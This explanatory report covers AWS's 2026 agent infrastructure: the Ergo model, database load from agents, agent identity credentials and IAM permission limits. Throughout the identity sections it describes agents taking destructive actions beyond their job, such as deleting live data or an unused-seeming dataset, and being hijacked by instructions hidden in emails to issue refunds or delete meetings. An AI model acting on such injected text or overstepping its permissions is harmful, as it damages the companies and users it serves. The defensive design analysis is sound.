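Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses 55 billion for each token. Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) explain in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* that it has 256 specialised parts, called experts, and selects eight for each token, along with one that it always uses. They call the design very conservative and approve of Amazon's choice to concentrate on its training data. Faisal (2026) reports in *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents* that Ergo can take in a million tokens at once. This helps an agent that has to keep track of a long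 history of files and tool results.

A model answers a request in two stages. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt, handling many tokens in parallel, so speed depends mainly on how fast the chip can calculate. During decoding, it generates the answer one token at a time. For each token, it must reread its active parameters and the intermediate results stored from earlier tokens, so speed depends mostly on how fast data can move from memory to the processor.

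If each parameter takes up one byte, Ergo reads 55 GB to produce a single model token. To answer one user at 400 model tokens a second, it would have to read 22 TB a second, and at 2,200 model tokens a second, 121 TB. Real systems spread the reading over many chips and use techniques that produce several model tokens per pass, but memory remains the main constraint.

Trainium3SR runs prefill on AWS's existing Trainium3 chip and decoding on a new chip built around static random-access memory (SRAM). SRAM sits on the chip itself, so data travels almost no distance, but the memory takes up a lot of space. TMTPost explains that adding much more SRAM to Trainium3 would have left less room for the circuits that prefill and training need. AWS therefore put the additional SRAM on a separate chip and connected the two chips over its own network.

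AWS says Ergo produces just over 400 model tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 in Ergo Turbo, a mode that adds Trainium3SR. Dotson describes the higher figure as a peak. Trainium3SR is in limited preview, with more capacity due over the coming months, so most customers can't plan on using it yet.

When a model generates tokens five and a half times faster, the agent using it speeds up by less, because the agent also spends time running tools. A coding agent might work through 200 steps, generating 600 tokens and then running a tool for two seconds at each step. At 400 tokens a second, it spends 300 seconds generating tokens and 400 running tools. At 2,200 tokens a second, generation takes about 55 seconds, but the tools still take 400. The total falls from 700 seconds to 455, a saving of 35%. To make the agent much faster, the company would have to speed up the tools as well.

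### What Ergo costs and how well it works

TMTPost reports that Ergo on Trainium3 costs $1 per million input model tokens and $3 per million output tokens through Bedrock, and it lists no separate price for Turbo. Input can make up most of an agent's bill even though each input token costs a third as much as an output token, because the agent resends its growing history to the model at every step. If an agent takes 50 steps, sending an average of 40,000 tokens of history and writing 500 tokens at each, the input totals 2 million tokens and costs $2, while the output costs 7.5 cents. Prompt caching, which stores the repeated part of the prompt for reuse, can reduce the input cost on models that support it.

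The cost of a task depends on how many tokens the agent uses as well as the price per token, so Amazon (2026) also reports the cost of whole tasks. On software tasks from Amazon's own businesses, Ergo averaged 14.3 minutes and $1.41 per task. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weights model from the Chinese company Moonshot, averaged 21.7 minutes and $1.58. AWS also said in the keynote that Ergo finished tasks 3.5 times as fast as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at about a tenth of the cost.

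Ergo also failed more often than the best closed models. It solved 65.4% of those software tasks, compared with 58.6% for Kimi and 85.3% for Opus 5.5. If the average costs include failed attempts, Ergo costs about $2.16 per solved task and Opus 5.5 about $16.50. That saving is large when a test can catch the failures automatically, but it can disappear when a person has to find and fix them, since a few minutes of an engineer's time costs more than the difference.

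Ergo performs poorly on long tasks. On Amazon's test of very long tasks, it succeeded 20.5% of the time, compared with 60.1% for Opus 5.5 and 72.6% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Companies would most like to leave agents unsupervised on tasks like these. Amazon keeps both sets of tasks private, so nobody outside the company can repeat the tests. Ergo looks stronger on AutomationBench-AA, a test of office work with an independently run leaderboard, where it scored 70.0, slightly above Opus 5.5's 69.5. Ergo therefore seems a reasonable choice for high-volume routine work but a poor one for a week-long engineering project.

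Any model can run short of capacity when many agents call it at once. Since October 2026, AgentCore Gateway has let a company list substitute models in order of preference. If the first model is overloaded or doesn't start answering in time, the gateway tries the next one. This keeps the agent running, but the substitute may choose different tools or make different mistakes, so the company has to test its agent with every model on the list.

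## Data services for agents that query in parallel

Many of the jobs companies give agents begin with a question about sales, stock or payment records kept in databases. Most databases accept queries in SQL, a standard language. An agent writes its own SQL, usually without knowing what the database's tables contain, so it needs many more queries than an analyst who has worked with them for years.

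### How an agent investigates a fall in sales

Suppose a retailer's sales, after returns, fell from 9,500 orders in October to 8,600 in November, and a manager asks an agent why.

1. The agent lists the tables and reads a few rows from each one that looks relevant. It finds three tables of orders, one of returns and one of stock.
2. It checks what the columns contain. A search for orders from "CA" returns nothing because the table spells out "California", so the agent corrects the query and runs it again.
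3. It sends forty queries at once. Each compares the two months in a different way, such as by state, product type, supplier or day of the week. In 38 of them, sales fell by a similar share in every group, so the agent discards the results. The other two point to kitchen goods and to one supplier.
4. The agent guesses that the supplier ran out of stock. Ten more queries show a full warehouse, so it drops the idea.
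5. Another round covers prices, deliveries and returns. Returns rose from 500 to 1,300, and nearly all the extra ones were pans from that supplier. They explain about 800 of the 900 missing orders.

The answer depends on perhaps four of more than sixty queries. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in real agents, and the "CA" mistake is one of its examples. The researchers, at the University of California, Berkeley, gave OpenAI's o3 model 22 tasks that each required data from two separate databases. They ran every task twice and labelled each action by hand. The agent averaged 12.67 SQL queries per run, but used only 1.26 of them to try to answer the whole question. It used the rest to explore tables and columns or test part of an answer. About half the runs ended in a correct answer.

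The same researchers tested whether extra queries improve accuracy, using BIRD, a benchmark of plain-language questions that a model has to answer with SQL. In one test, several agents tried each question independently and another agent chose among their answers. In the other, a single agent kept querying until it was satisfied. Success rates rose by between 14% and 70% as the number of queries grew. Both tests used GPT-4o-mini and a small version of Qwen2.5-Coder, which are weak models by the standards of late 2026. A stronger model may get more answers right the first time and gain less from repetition.

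### What this does to a database built for a few analysts

Suppose a database can run twenty queries at a time and each takes two seconds. Ten analysts would rarely notice a delay. If an agent sends a thousand queries at once, the last one finishes after 100 seconds. An analyst who submits a query just after the burst waits behind all of them unless the database prioritizes queries from people.

MotherDuck, which sells a hosted analytical database, reported in September 2026 that agents had run 29 times more queries than humans in the previous month, based on a slice of its own query history. Its customers may have adopted agents earlier than most companies, so the ratio at a bank, for example, could be much lower. Still, MotherDuck counted actual queries, while Garman's "super users" claim has no such count to support it.

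Agents also make a database repeat work. All forty queries in step 3 have to find the orders for two months and match them with returns before grouping the results. A database that treats every query as unrelated does this forty times. To measure the overlap, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini attempt each BIRD question fifty times, then broke the database's plan for each query into smaller operations, such as reading a table or joining two. Distinct operations often made up less than 10–20% of the total. The overlap is probably smaller across a company, where agents work on different questions, but agents investigating one problem, as in the example, do resemble the experiment. Duplicates may also account for a different share of computing time than of operations.

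Reading the same data repeatedly also costs money. Amazon Athena, the AWS service for querying files in S3, normally charges for the amount of data each query reads. At an illustrative $5 per terabyte, forty queries that each read the same 20 GB would cost $4, while reading the data once and reusing it would cost 10 cents. If a company's agents ran 500 such investigations a day, the daily cost would be $2,000 without reuse and $50 with it.

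Athena customers can instead reserve computing capacity, with no charge for data read. In February 2026, AWS cut the shortest reservation to one minute (AWS, *Amazon Athena now supports 1-minute reservations and 4 DPU minimum capacity*, 2026). A reservation caps the cost of a burst of queries, but queries that don't fit have to wait.

### Why AWS chose DuckDB

AWS mainly handles these bursts with DuckDB, an open-source database for analysis. DuckDB runs inside the program that uses it and can query common data files directly (AWS, 2026), whereas most databases are separate servers that programs contact over a network. In August 2026, AWS agreed to buy DuckLabs, the company behind DuckDB. The deal did not include the DuckDB project, which remains free under an independent foundation, according to Amazon's *AWS to acquire DuckLabs, the Amsterdam-based company behind DuckDB* (2026).

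Large analytics systems such as Apache Spark split each query across a cluster of machines. This works well for enormous tables, but organising the cluster takes time. *DuckDB and AWS make the case for single-node analytics* (Faye, 2026) reports two reasons to use one machine instead. Hannes Mühleisen, who co-created DuckDB, cited an analysis of Amazon Redshift, AWS's data warehouse, in which the vast majority of queries processed relatively little data. Andy Warfield of AWS said the average EC2 server is about fifty times as capable as when the service began twenty years ago, so many more jobs now fit on one machine.

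An agent would have to wait for a cluster to start in every round of queries, so a five-second delay would add 50 seconds to a ten-round investigation. With DuckDB, the agent could also load the two months of orders into its own session and run all forty queries there. It would read the files from S3 once, and none of the queries would reach the shared database.

### How DuckDB works in Athena

Athena has to handle very large queries as well as small ones, so DuckLabs built an extension, DuckDB Scales, that spreads a query across many machines. According to GeekRadar's *DuckDB comes to Amazon Athena. A single machine gets a head start* (2026), one process starts on the query immediately. If it is still running a few seconds later, a group of workers starts the same query in parallel. Athena returns whichever answer arrives first and cancels the other run.

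To count returns by supplier, each worker counts the returns in its own files and writes subtotals to shared storage. A second round of work adds up the subtotals for each supplier. Mullins (2026) explains in *DuckDB Scales. Who Should Be Worried?* that this makes recovery simple, because Athena can retry only the part that failed. The drawback is that the workers have to read and write more data.

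DuckLabs timed one query from a standard benchmark on 100 TB of data. It took 37.5 seconds with 64 workers and 11.1 seconds with 256. The larger group was more than three times as fast but used about 18% more worker time, not counting start-up, storage or the coordinating machine. The test shows that DuckDB can now handle huge queries, but it didn't cover an agent sending a thousand small ones.

AWS claims that the new engine runs queries up to twice as fast as Athena's previous version and costs up to 50% less on queries of 100 GB or more. CBINEWS adds that queries under 10 GB make up 90% of daily use and also run twice as fast. Most of an agent's exploratory queries are probably under 10 GB, so the published cost saving doesn't apply to them. The agent might therefore finish sooner without its owner paying less per query, and the total bill could rise if faster results lead the agent to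 run more queries.

The new engine is in preview in five AWS Regions, and general availability is planned for 2027 (DuckDB, 2026). Mullins writes that it is already the default in those Regions for new Athena workgroups, which are groups of users and queries that share settings. It can't yet run queries that combine S3 files with data in an outside database, so agents still need the older engine, which is based on the open-source project Trino, for those queries. Mullins also notes that PostHog, a software analytics company, announced in November that it was moving its data warehouse in the opposite direction, from DuckDB to its own version of Trino.

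### DuckDB and faster queries elsewhere in AWS

AWS added DuckDB to Aurora PostgreSQL, a database for running applications, before adding it to Athena. Gillin (2026) reported the change in September in *AWS embeds DuckDB in its PostgreSQL DBMS to speed queries*. A single query can now combine today's orders in Aurora with older orders in S3, so a company doesn't need to copy the old records into Aurora first. AWS charges no separate fee, but Owen (2026) notes in *What Amazon buying DuckDB's makers means for Aurora users* that these queries use Aurora's computing power and generate charges for S3 requests. So a retailer that lets an agent explore its live order database should check that the agent doesn't slow down the checkout.

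*AWS re:Invent* (Faisal, 2026) reports that DuckDB will also come to Amazon EMR, which runs large data-processing jobs, and to Redshift during 2027. According to CBINEWS, AWS's next analytics services will share DuckDB's version of SQL. This should help agents, because a model that has learned one version of SQL often makes small mistakes in another.

Redshift has already become faster at running queries it hasn't seen before. It compiles each new query into code, which takes time, but it can reuse that code when the query is repeated. Reuse works well for a dashboard that repeats the same queries, but an agent keeps writing new ones. Redshift now starts running a new query with ready-made pieces of code while it compiles a specialised version in the background. daily.dev's *Amazon Redshift increases performance for new queries in dashboards and ETL workloads*, which reproduces an AWS notice,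 reports a speed-up of up to seven times. AWS turned this on by default in all its commercial Regions at no extra cost.

### AWS Context and the meaning of the data

An agent with a faster engine can still count the wrong orders. In the example, the agent found three order tables and couldn't tell from their names which one the company trusts. AWS Context is a map of a company's data and business terms that agents can consult before they write a query. CBINEWS gives the example of a finance report and an operational system that define "valid order" differently. Context can record both definitions and mark which dashboard is authoritative.

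Context builds the map by inferring relationships among datasets, business rules and other company knowledge. For example, it might infer that a customer number in the orders table refers to the same person as an account number in the returns table. Data stewards, the employees responsible for the quality of a company's data, review these links in the AWS console. According to the AWS consultancy Caylent, they promote the links they trust to production and add definitions and rules for using the data. Caylent also notes Context uses the same underlying technology as Amazon Quick, AWS's assistant for office work, so customers were using that technology before Context existed.

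The map draws on AWS's own data catalogues and those of the data companies Snowflake and Databricks. *AWS enters the context layer race with a graph that learns* (2026) explains that Context publishes its information about the data in Apache Iceberg, an open table format, so other companies' tools can read it. AWS announced Context in the summer of 2026. Faisal reports that it is now generally available and that creating a map is free, although companies still pay for the queries agents run on the data itself.

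AWS has added related features to older services. In June, AWS (2026) announced a preview of search by meaning in Glue Data Catalog, its index of a company's tables. An agent gets a definition and advice on using the data with each table it finds. Companies can also attach business descriptions directly to files in S3, and this feature is generally available.

When an agent queries Context, the query inherits the caller's existing permissions from IAM and from Lake Formation, the AWS service that controls access to analytical data. An agent working with the permissions of a sales manager who can't open the payroll tables can't open them through Context either.

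The Berkeley study offers some evidence that this kind of information helps. Liu and colleagues repeated their 44 attempts with hints from experts, such as which column held the relevant information. The average number of queries fell 18%, from 12.67 to 10.38, and attempts at part of an answer fell 37%. The published results don't cover whether more answers were correct. Links that software infers may also be less reliable than hints from experts.

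### How a wrong definition spreads

Suppose finance counts an order as valid only if the customer keeps the goods, while the sales system counts every paid order. Finance's definition gives the fall from 9,500 to 8,600. Under the sales system's definition, orders fell only 1%, from 10,000 to 9,900. If a steward marks the sales definition as authoritative, the agent will report that orders barely changed and miss the faulty pans. Agents that forecast revenue or order stock will use the same figure, and people may take their agreement as confirmation.

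An analyst with a wrong definition that only they use usually spoils only a few reports. Context can spread one mistake to every agent in the company, but a steward can also correct it for all of them at once. The stewards' review therefore matters more than in an ordinary catalogue. Permissions don't prevent these mistakes, because the agents are allowed to read both tables.

Context also changes with use. Swami Sivasubramanian of AWS said it learns "which sources produce correct results and which parts get used." Usage is a risky signal, because agents may use a table often only because Context recommended it. TechTarget quotes a critic who warned that such a map could "replicate and distribute the errors without human intervention" and asked what feedback would correct them. A company can check for such errors by keeping a set of questions with known answers and running them whenever the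 map changes.

Correct information can also go out of date. Liu and colleagues describe a stored note that says all the relevant sales data is in three tables. If the company later adds a fourth, an agent that trusts the note will leave it out.

### AWS and the agent-first database

Liu and colleagues used their experiments to argue for a new kind of database. Their paper proposes a research direction, and they did not build the full system or measure how much time it would save. Two of them, Ion Stoica and Matei Zaharia, co-founded Databricks, which competes with AWS in analytics. The table compares their main proposals with the nearest AWS services.

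| Proposal | Nearest AWS service | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Save what agents learn about the data so others can reuse it | AWS Context | Stewards review inferred links |
| Search by meaning across tables, columns and rows | Glue Data Catalog search | Finds tables through their descriptions and structure |
| Return hints and cost warnings with query results | AWS Context, for hints | Agents consult the map; no cost warnings described |
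| Share work among similar queries and accept approximate answers | None described for Athena's new engine | DuckDB makes each query faster |
| Make cheap copies of a database for trial changes | Aurora | Existing copies are not designed for thousands of trials |

AWS's services match the proposed design most closely on context. The largest gap is in sharing work between queries and giving approximate answers, which would reduce the load itself. In the proposed design, an agent sends its queries with a short note about their purpose and the accuracy it needs. At step 3, the agent only has to find the groups in which sales fell most. The database could match orders with returns once for all forty queries, or estimate the answers from a sample and leave exact counts for the final check. However, the researchers warn that an agent given too rough an answer may send more queries and take longer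 overall.

Athena's new engine makes each of those forty queries faster, but AWS hasn't described a way for it to detect overlap between them. The engine even duplicates some work when it races one machine against a cluster to save time.

Agents that change data create a different load. To reassign the crew of a delayed flight, an agent might try dozens of schedules, each with its own set of database updates, and keep only one. At Neon, a database company, Liu and colleagues observed that agents created 20 times as many database branches (separate working copies) as humans and undid changes 50 times as often. Aurora can already copy a database without duplicating all its data, by storing only what changes afterwards. But the researchers think such systems are still far from letting agents create thousands of nearly identical copies and quickly discard all but one.

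## How an agent gets its own identity

When agents share an IAM role, AWS can't tell their requests apart, and an attacker who takes over one agent gains the permissions of all of them. Suppose a retailer runs three agents under one role. One answers customers' questions, one issues refunds and one orders stock. The role has to cover all three jobs, so the agent that answers questions can also issue refunds and place orders. An attacker who takes over that agent by hiding instructions in a customer's email can use all the role's permissions. Removing those permissions to stop one agent would also stop the other two. Similarly, a coding agent that borrows an engineer's credentials can do whatever the engineer can.

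IAM has long let companies create a separate role for each agent, but someone has to maintain them, and AWS limits how many roles an account can have. AWS's *Session policies for Amazon EKS Pod Identity* describes a partial fix for Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service (EKS), which runs programs packaged in containers. Administrators can narrow a role's permissions for each program without creating more roles. Programs that share a role can also label their sessions, but a program usually sets its own label, so a compromised program can use a misleading one.

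### Naming a running program

The new feature in IAM, in preview since re:Invent 2026, gives each agent its own workload identity, which belongs to a running program rather than a person. It uses SPIFFE, an open standard for naming running programs and giving them short-lived credentials that other programs can verify. A SPIFFE name has the general form `spiffe://trust-domain/workload-identifier`, according to SPIRL, which makes identity software. The trust domain is the group of programs that one issuer vouches for. The retailer's refund agent might be named `spiffe://retailer.example/production/refund-agent`.

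Anyone can type that name, so the agent needs proof that it belongs to it. The proof comes from attestation, in which the environment running a program supplies facts about it. 林, citing AWS, reports that STS compares these facts with an identity template before it issues a credential. For the refund agent, the process would go roughly like this:

1. An administrator writes a template that specifies which facts a program must match and how to build its name.
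2. AgentCore Runtime starts the agent and supplies facts about it, such as which agent it is and which AWS account it runs in.
3. STS compares the facts with the template. If they match, it fills in the agent's SPIFFE name.
4. STS issues a signed credential that contains the name and an expiry time.
5. The agent presents the credential to the retailer's payment service, which checks the signature, the name and the expiry time. The payment service then decides whether to accept the request.

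The protection depends on step 2. If an attacker takes over the agent that answers questions and makes it request the refund agent's identity, Runtime still supplies facts about the agent that is actually running. Those facts don't match the refund agent's template, so STS denies the request.

A template for agents' names has to include something specific to each agent. SPIRL's *AWS Web Identity Token* describes a template from SPIRL's own product that builds a name from the AWS account number and a label for the environment, such as "production". If the retailer used only those two facts, all three of its production agents would get the same name.

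Customers could already use SPIFFE on AWS, but they had to run the software themselves. AWS's *Implement SPIFFE/SPIRE authorization on Amazon EKS* explains how to install SPIRE, SPIFFE's reference software, across several EKS clusters. With the new feature, AWS does much of that work. According to 林, a company can also manage identities centrally for all its AWS accounts, and AWS puts the company's organisation ID in the resource name.

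### Supported environments and sub-agents

林 reports that the preview supports programs on EKS, AgentCore Runtime and AgentCore Gateway. Amazon's news brief also lists a product called EKS Workload Identity, but KBY Technologies found few details about it there. EKS Workload Identity is probably the part of the feature that serves programs on EKS. Its name differs from that of the older EKS Pod Identity, which gives programs ordinary IAM permissions (AWS, 2025).

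Some agents hand parts of a task to sub-agents. A refund agent might start one to read the customer's messages and another to check for fraud. KBY Technologies, relaying IT Pro's coverage of the keynote, writes that every sub-agent will get its own verifiable identity and credentials. This would let the retailer deny payment access to the sub-agent that reads messages, since it is the most exposed to hidden instructions.

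It is less clear how AWS will tell sub-agents apart. If each runs in its own container or session, the environment can supply separate facts about each one. But many sub-agents are only separate conversations with a model, run by the same program, and the environment can identify only that program. The developer would have to split the program up or rely on it to label its own sub-agents, and attestation is supposed to remove the need to trust self-chosen labels.

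### How long the credentials last

AWS issues two kinds of credential. A JSON Web Token (JWT) is a short piece of signed text that a program attaches to a request. An X.509 certificate, the kind websites use to prove their addresses, comes with a private key that the program keeps and uses to prove it owns the certificate when it opens a connection. Anyone who copies an ordinary JWT can usually use it until it expires, but a copied certificate is useless without its private key.

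That difference may explain why JWTs have the shorter limit. According to 林, they last up to one hour. X.509 certificates last 12 hours by default, and administrators can choose any period from one to 12 hours. The service that verifies a program can also set its own limit, from 15 minutes to 12 hours.

If someone steals a one-hour token 20 minutes after STS issues it, they have 40 minutes to use it, whereas a stolen permanent key would work until somebody noticed. The default certificate lifetime of 12 hours is long for many agents. A microVM session in AgentCore Runtime lasts at most eight hours, so the certificate could remain valid for hours after the session that used it has ended. The retailer could choose a one-hour lifetime, but the certificate would then need to be renewed more often. An attacker's software can still send thousands of requests in an hour, so a short lifetime reduces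 the damage from a theft but doesn't eliminate it.

### Identities, roles and AgentCore Identity

A SPIFFE name identifies a program, while an IAM role gives it permissions. On 2 December, KBY Technologies could not yet say how the two would work together in the new feature. It warned that an agent running under a broad role has all of that role's permissions "whatever label its identity carries". If the retailer gives its three agents separate names but the same role, AWS can tell them apart, yet the agent that answers questions can still issue refunds. To prevent that, the retailer also has to restrict each agent's permissions.

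An older AWS service, IAM Roles Anywhere, is one way to connect a name to a role. Microsoft's *Amazon Web Services Federation* explains that a program can present an X.509 certificate with a SPIFFE name, take on an IAM role and receive temporary credentials. The program then uses them to call AWS services as usual.

AgentCore Identity, launched in 2025, mainly helps agents access services outside AWS, such as Slack or Salesforce. According to TrueFoundry, which sells software for managing agents, these services don't accept SPIFFE credentials. Many use OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a program access part of an account without knowing the user's password. The program presents an access token, a temporary credential that specifies what the program may do.

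According to AWS's *Provide identity and credential management for agent applications*, AgentCore Identity has a directory that gives each agent a unique name and a vault that holds access tokens and API keys. An agent has to prove its workload identity to get a credential from the vault. Developers therefore don't have to put passwords in an agent's code, where anyone who can read the code could copy them. The service has ready-made connections for Google, GitHub, Slack, Salesforce and Atlassian.

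The retailer's refund agent might use all three systems:

| | IAM role | Agent identity in IAM | AgentCore Identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Gives permissions on AWS | Proves which program is running | Manages access to outside services |
| Credential | Temporary AWS credentials | JWT or X.509 certificate with a SPIFFE name | OAuth access tokens and API keys |
| Use by the refund agent | Read an order stored on AWS | Identify itself to the payment service | Update the customer's case in Salesforce |
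| Release stage | Generally available | Preview | Generally available |

AWS also calls the agent records in AgentCore Identity "workload identities", which is confusing. These records predate the SPIFFE feature and work with OAuth, so a company that already uses AgentCore Identity doesn't automatically have the new SPIFFE credentials.

### Acting as itself or for a user

An agent that orders stock every night works for the retailer as a whole, so it can act under its own identity, with access only to the stock system. OAuth supports this with the client credentials grant, in which the agent proves its identity and receives a token without involving a user.

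Suppose an assistant that answers employees' questions can read both sales and payroll records because some of its users need each. If it acts under its own identity, a sales clerk could ask for a colleague's salary, and the payroll system would receive a request from an agent with permission to read it. The only safeguard would be the model's refusal, which a cleverly worded question might get around. If the assistant instead acts on the clerk's behalf, the payroll system can check the clerk's permissions and deny the request regardless of what the model does. AWS says it aims to give an agent "no more access than the person it's working for".

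For this to work, AgentCore has to know who the user is. An agent starts with a token that AWS signs, which can identify both the agent and the user. AWS lists three calls for obtaining one:

- `GetWorkloadAccessToken` identifies only the agent.
- `GetWorkloadAccessTokenForJWT` also identifies a user, based on the signed token from the user's sign-in.
- `GetWorkloadAccessTokenForUserId` identifies a user from an ID that the application supplies.

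The third option, sending a user ID, is convenient for applications with their own sign-in systems, but AgentCore can't verify the ID because it has no signature. If a bug sends Ben's ID while Maria is using the assistant, the assistant could get access to Ben's calendar. The signed token avoids this mistake because its contents come from the system that checked Maria's identity.

The token from AWS works inside AgentCore, but the calendar or payroll system requires a separate one. If the agent passes on Maria's credentials, that system can't distinguish the agent from Maria. It can apply her permissions but not stricter rules for the agent, such as letting it read her expenses but not approve them.

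### The on-behalf-of exchange

Since 30 April 2026, AgentCore Identity has been able to exchange a user's token for one that names both the user and the agent. The new token works only with the system the agent needs to call, and it carries narrower permissions than the original. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (2026) announced the feature as generally available in 14 Regions.

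Suppose Maria asks her company's travel assistant whether it has paid for her last trip.

1. Maria signs in through her company's identity provider, the system that checks its employees' accounts. The assistant receives an access token for her.
2. The assistant needs her expense claims, so it asks AgentCore Identity for a token for the expenses system.
3. AgentCore Identity arranges the exchange, using Maria's token and the assistant's own identity.
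4. The assistant receives a new token and sends it to the expenses system with its request.
5. The expenses system checks that the token is genuine and meant for it, then returns only the claims that Maria and the assistant may both see.

The two tokens might contain the following:

| | Maria's original token | Token for the expenses system |
|---|---|---|
| User | Maria | Maria |
| Agent | None | Travel assistant |
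| Accepted by | Travel assistant | Expenses system |
| Permission | Use the assistant | Read expense claims |

If the assistant sends the new token to the payroll system by mistake, payroll should reject it because the token is for a different system. An attacker who steals it from the expenses system can't use it on payroll either. If the company had set up every system to accept Maria's original token, one theft could have exposed all of them.

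These protections depend on the systems that receive the tokens. If the expenses system reads Maria's name but ignores the agent's, it will give the assistant all the access that the token's permissions and her account allow. The permissions also have to be narrow. A token that allows the assistant to "manage expenses" lets it delete a claim as well as read one, even if the token names the right user and agent.

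### User consent

Before the on-behalf-of exchange, developers had to ask users for consent separately for each system. AgentCore Identity still supports this method, and agents need it for many outside services. Suppose Maria wants the travel assistant to add flights to her Google Calendar. The assistant requests a calendar token from the vault, but the vault doesn't have one yet, so it returns a link. Maria opens the link, signs in to Google and sees which permissions the assistant is requesting. If she approves, Google issues a token and AgentCore stores it in the vault.

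The next time the assistant needs Maria's calendar, it can use the stored token. According to AWS, users don't have to approve access again while the token remains valid. But Maria approved changes to her calendar so that the assistant could add a flight, before anyone knew what it would do in later tasks. A month later, a hidden instruction in an email could make it delete her meetings, and her original approval would still cover the request.

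With the on-behalf-of exchange, Maria doesn't see a separate prompt for the expenses system. AWS presents this as removing friction. It makes sense inside a company, where the employer owns the expenses system and can decide in advance which agents may use it. People who see a prompt for every system also tend to click "approve" without reading it. But Maria may not know which systems the assistant uses in her name, so in practice her employer decides this for her.

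The risk of an action should determine whether an agent asks for approval again. In a post on its security blog, AWS contrasts checking a bank balance with wiring several thousand dollars to a new payee, and notes that many applications check identity only once, at sign-in. An agent could read Maria's claims without asking but need her approval before it books a flight. This works best if the approval request goes directly to her phone, since a manipulated agent could misdescribe the booking in its own chat window. According to NHI Mgmt Group, the identity company Descope complains that Amazon Cognito, AWS's sign-in service, lacks this kind of separate approval.

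### What the identity proves

A valid SPIFFE credential proves that STS issued a particular name to a program after the environment it runs in confirmed its identity. This lets the payment service distinguish the refund agent's requests from those of the agent that answers questions, but the credential doesn't show whether a refund is justified.

This limit matters more for agents than for other software because an agent's actions can change while its code stays the same. If a customer emails the refund agent and persuades it to pay a false claim, the agent's code is unchanged and its identity is still valid, so the payment service receives a genuine request for a payment that should not be made.

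Attestation also depends on which facts the environment checks. If the template checks only the agent's name and account, an employee who can update the agent could replace its code and keep the same identity. A template that also checked a fingerprint of the container image would catch the replacement, but the administrator would have to update the template for every new version. In either case, the company has to control who can change the agent and the template.

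An identity is still useful when an agent goes wrong. The retailer can block the refund agent while the other two keep working, and it can find the refund agent's requests in the logs without sorting through all the others.

### Agents on laptops and in other clouds

Descope, which sells identity software and so benefits from criticizing AWS, argues more broadly that AWS poorly serves agents outside its own cloud. According to an NHI Mgmt Group analysis last updated in October 2026, Descope says these agents still need AWS credentials to register and use AWS's identity service. A company with agents in three clouds might have to manage access in three places, and could easily miss one when it shuts an agent down.

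AWS claims the opposite in its documentation, which says that AgentCore Identity manages agents consistently wherever they run, including on a company's own machines. Both descriptions can be accurate, because an agent in another cloud can have a record in AgentCore Identity but has to reach it through AWS. IAM Roles Anywhere makes this safer by letting the agent exchange a certificate for temporary credentials instead of storing a permanent AWS key. The agent still depends on AWS, and the new preview doesn't change that, since all three environments it supports belong to AWS.

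AWS has made more progress with agents that run on its cloud and need to call services elsewhere. AWS (2026) describes a feature that lets programs exchange their AWS credentials for short-lived tokens (JWTs), which other clouds, software companies and a customer's own applications can accept. An agent on AWS can therefore sign in to a database in another cloud without a stored password, if the database's owner has set it up to trust tokens from that AWS account. AWS extended the feature to its European Sovereign Cloud in August.

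Coding agents on laptops are harder to identify because they run on the user's machine and often use the user's credentials. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) suggests using the labels that coding agents already leave when they start other programs. Claude Code, for example, sets a variable containing its session number. A company's identity provider could add these details to the token it issues, so that AWS receives the agent's name and session as well as the engineer's identity. Steele points out that agents generally don't try to hide. But anyone who controls the laptop can remove or change the variable, so the label alone is much weaker evidence than facts from AgentCore Runtime. The company also needs a way to verify the label before issuing the token.

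Google Cloud's approach is close to AWS's. Its *Agent Identity overview* describes giving each agent a SPIFFE identity, separate from the user's, with attestation and an X.509 certificate. Google also ties agents' credentials to private keys, which makes a stolen token much harder to use than an ordinary JWT. Its vault for outside services accepts the agent's SPIFFE identity directly, so Google combines two functions that AWS offers through separate products. Microsoft manages agents with Entra Agent ID, part of Entra, its directory of users and programs. Microsoft notes that Entra doesn't accept AWS IAM credentials directly, so an agent on AWS first needs a certificate or signed token that Entra trusts. A shared standard makes these connections easier to build, but each company still has to decide which outside identities to trust and what to let them do.

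AWS warns that an attacker who compromises an identity in one cloud can use it to get into a second cloud that trusts it. If the retailer lets its refund agent on AWS read customer records in Google Cloud, an attacker who takes over the agent can read them too. The agent's credential will still be valid in Google Cloud, so the retailer has to limit the agent's access in both clouds and be ready to revoke it in both.

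## Limiting what an agent may do in an AWS account

A separate identity lets AWS recognise an agent's requests, and IAM policies determine which of them succeed. A policy lists actions, the resources they apply to and any conditions. Neha Rungta of AWS, quoted by Albertson, wants agents to make their own plans without choosing their permissions. For example, an agent investigating a fall in sales can decide which files to compare and change its plan halfway, but it can open only the files an administrator has already allowed.

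### Why an employee's permissions are too broad for an agent

Companies often give employees more access than they normally use. An engineer may have permission to delete any file in the company's storage because nobody can predict which files will need deleting. The company relies on the engineer to recognise live customer data and leave it alone. A coding agent that uses the engineer's credentials has the same access but lacks the engineer's judgement.

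AWS therefore tells customers to assume that an agent may use every permission it has. In its examples, an agent might mistake live data for temporary files, or wrongly conclude that nobody uses an expensive dataset and delete it to save money. An attacker might steer the agent with text hidden in its input. A tool the agent connects to might contain tampered code that uses the agent's credentials to copy data out. A more accurate model would make fewer of the first two mistakes but would not stop the tampered tool.

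An agent's speed makes each of these worse. If an engineer deletes the wrong files by hand, one every five seconds, and notices after a minute, the company loses 12 files. An agent sending 500 deletion requests a second would delete 30,000 in the same minute.

Agents' permissions also tend to grow. When an agent gets an "access denied" error, the quickest fix is to add the missing permission, and developers rarely go back to remove it. AWS lists this as a common mistake, along with giving an agent every permission for a service for convenience. An agent that started with read-only access can end up able to write and delete in several services.

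*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that AWS fixed two flaws in its AgentCore developer software that could have exposed a role's credentials. The potential damage depended on what that role could do, which is another reason to keep each role's permissions narrow.

### How AWS decides a request

AWS denies every request by default. To decide whether to make an exception, it applies these rules:

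1. If any applicable policy explicitly denies the action, AWS denies the request, whatever the other policies allow.
2. Otherwise, at least one policy must grant permission. This is usually a policy attached to the agent's role.
3. Every ceiling that applies must also allow the action. A ceiling limits permissions but never grants any.

AWS has four main ceilings:

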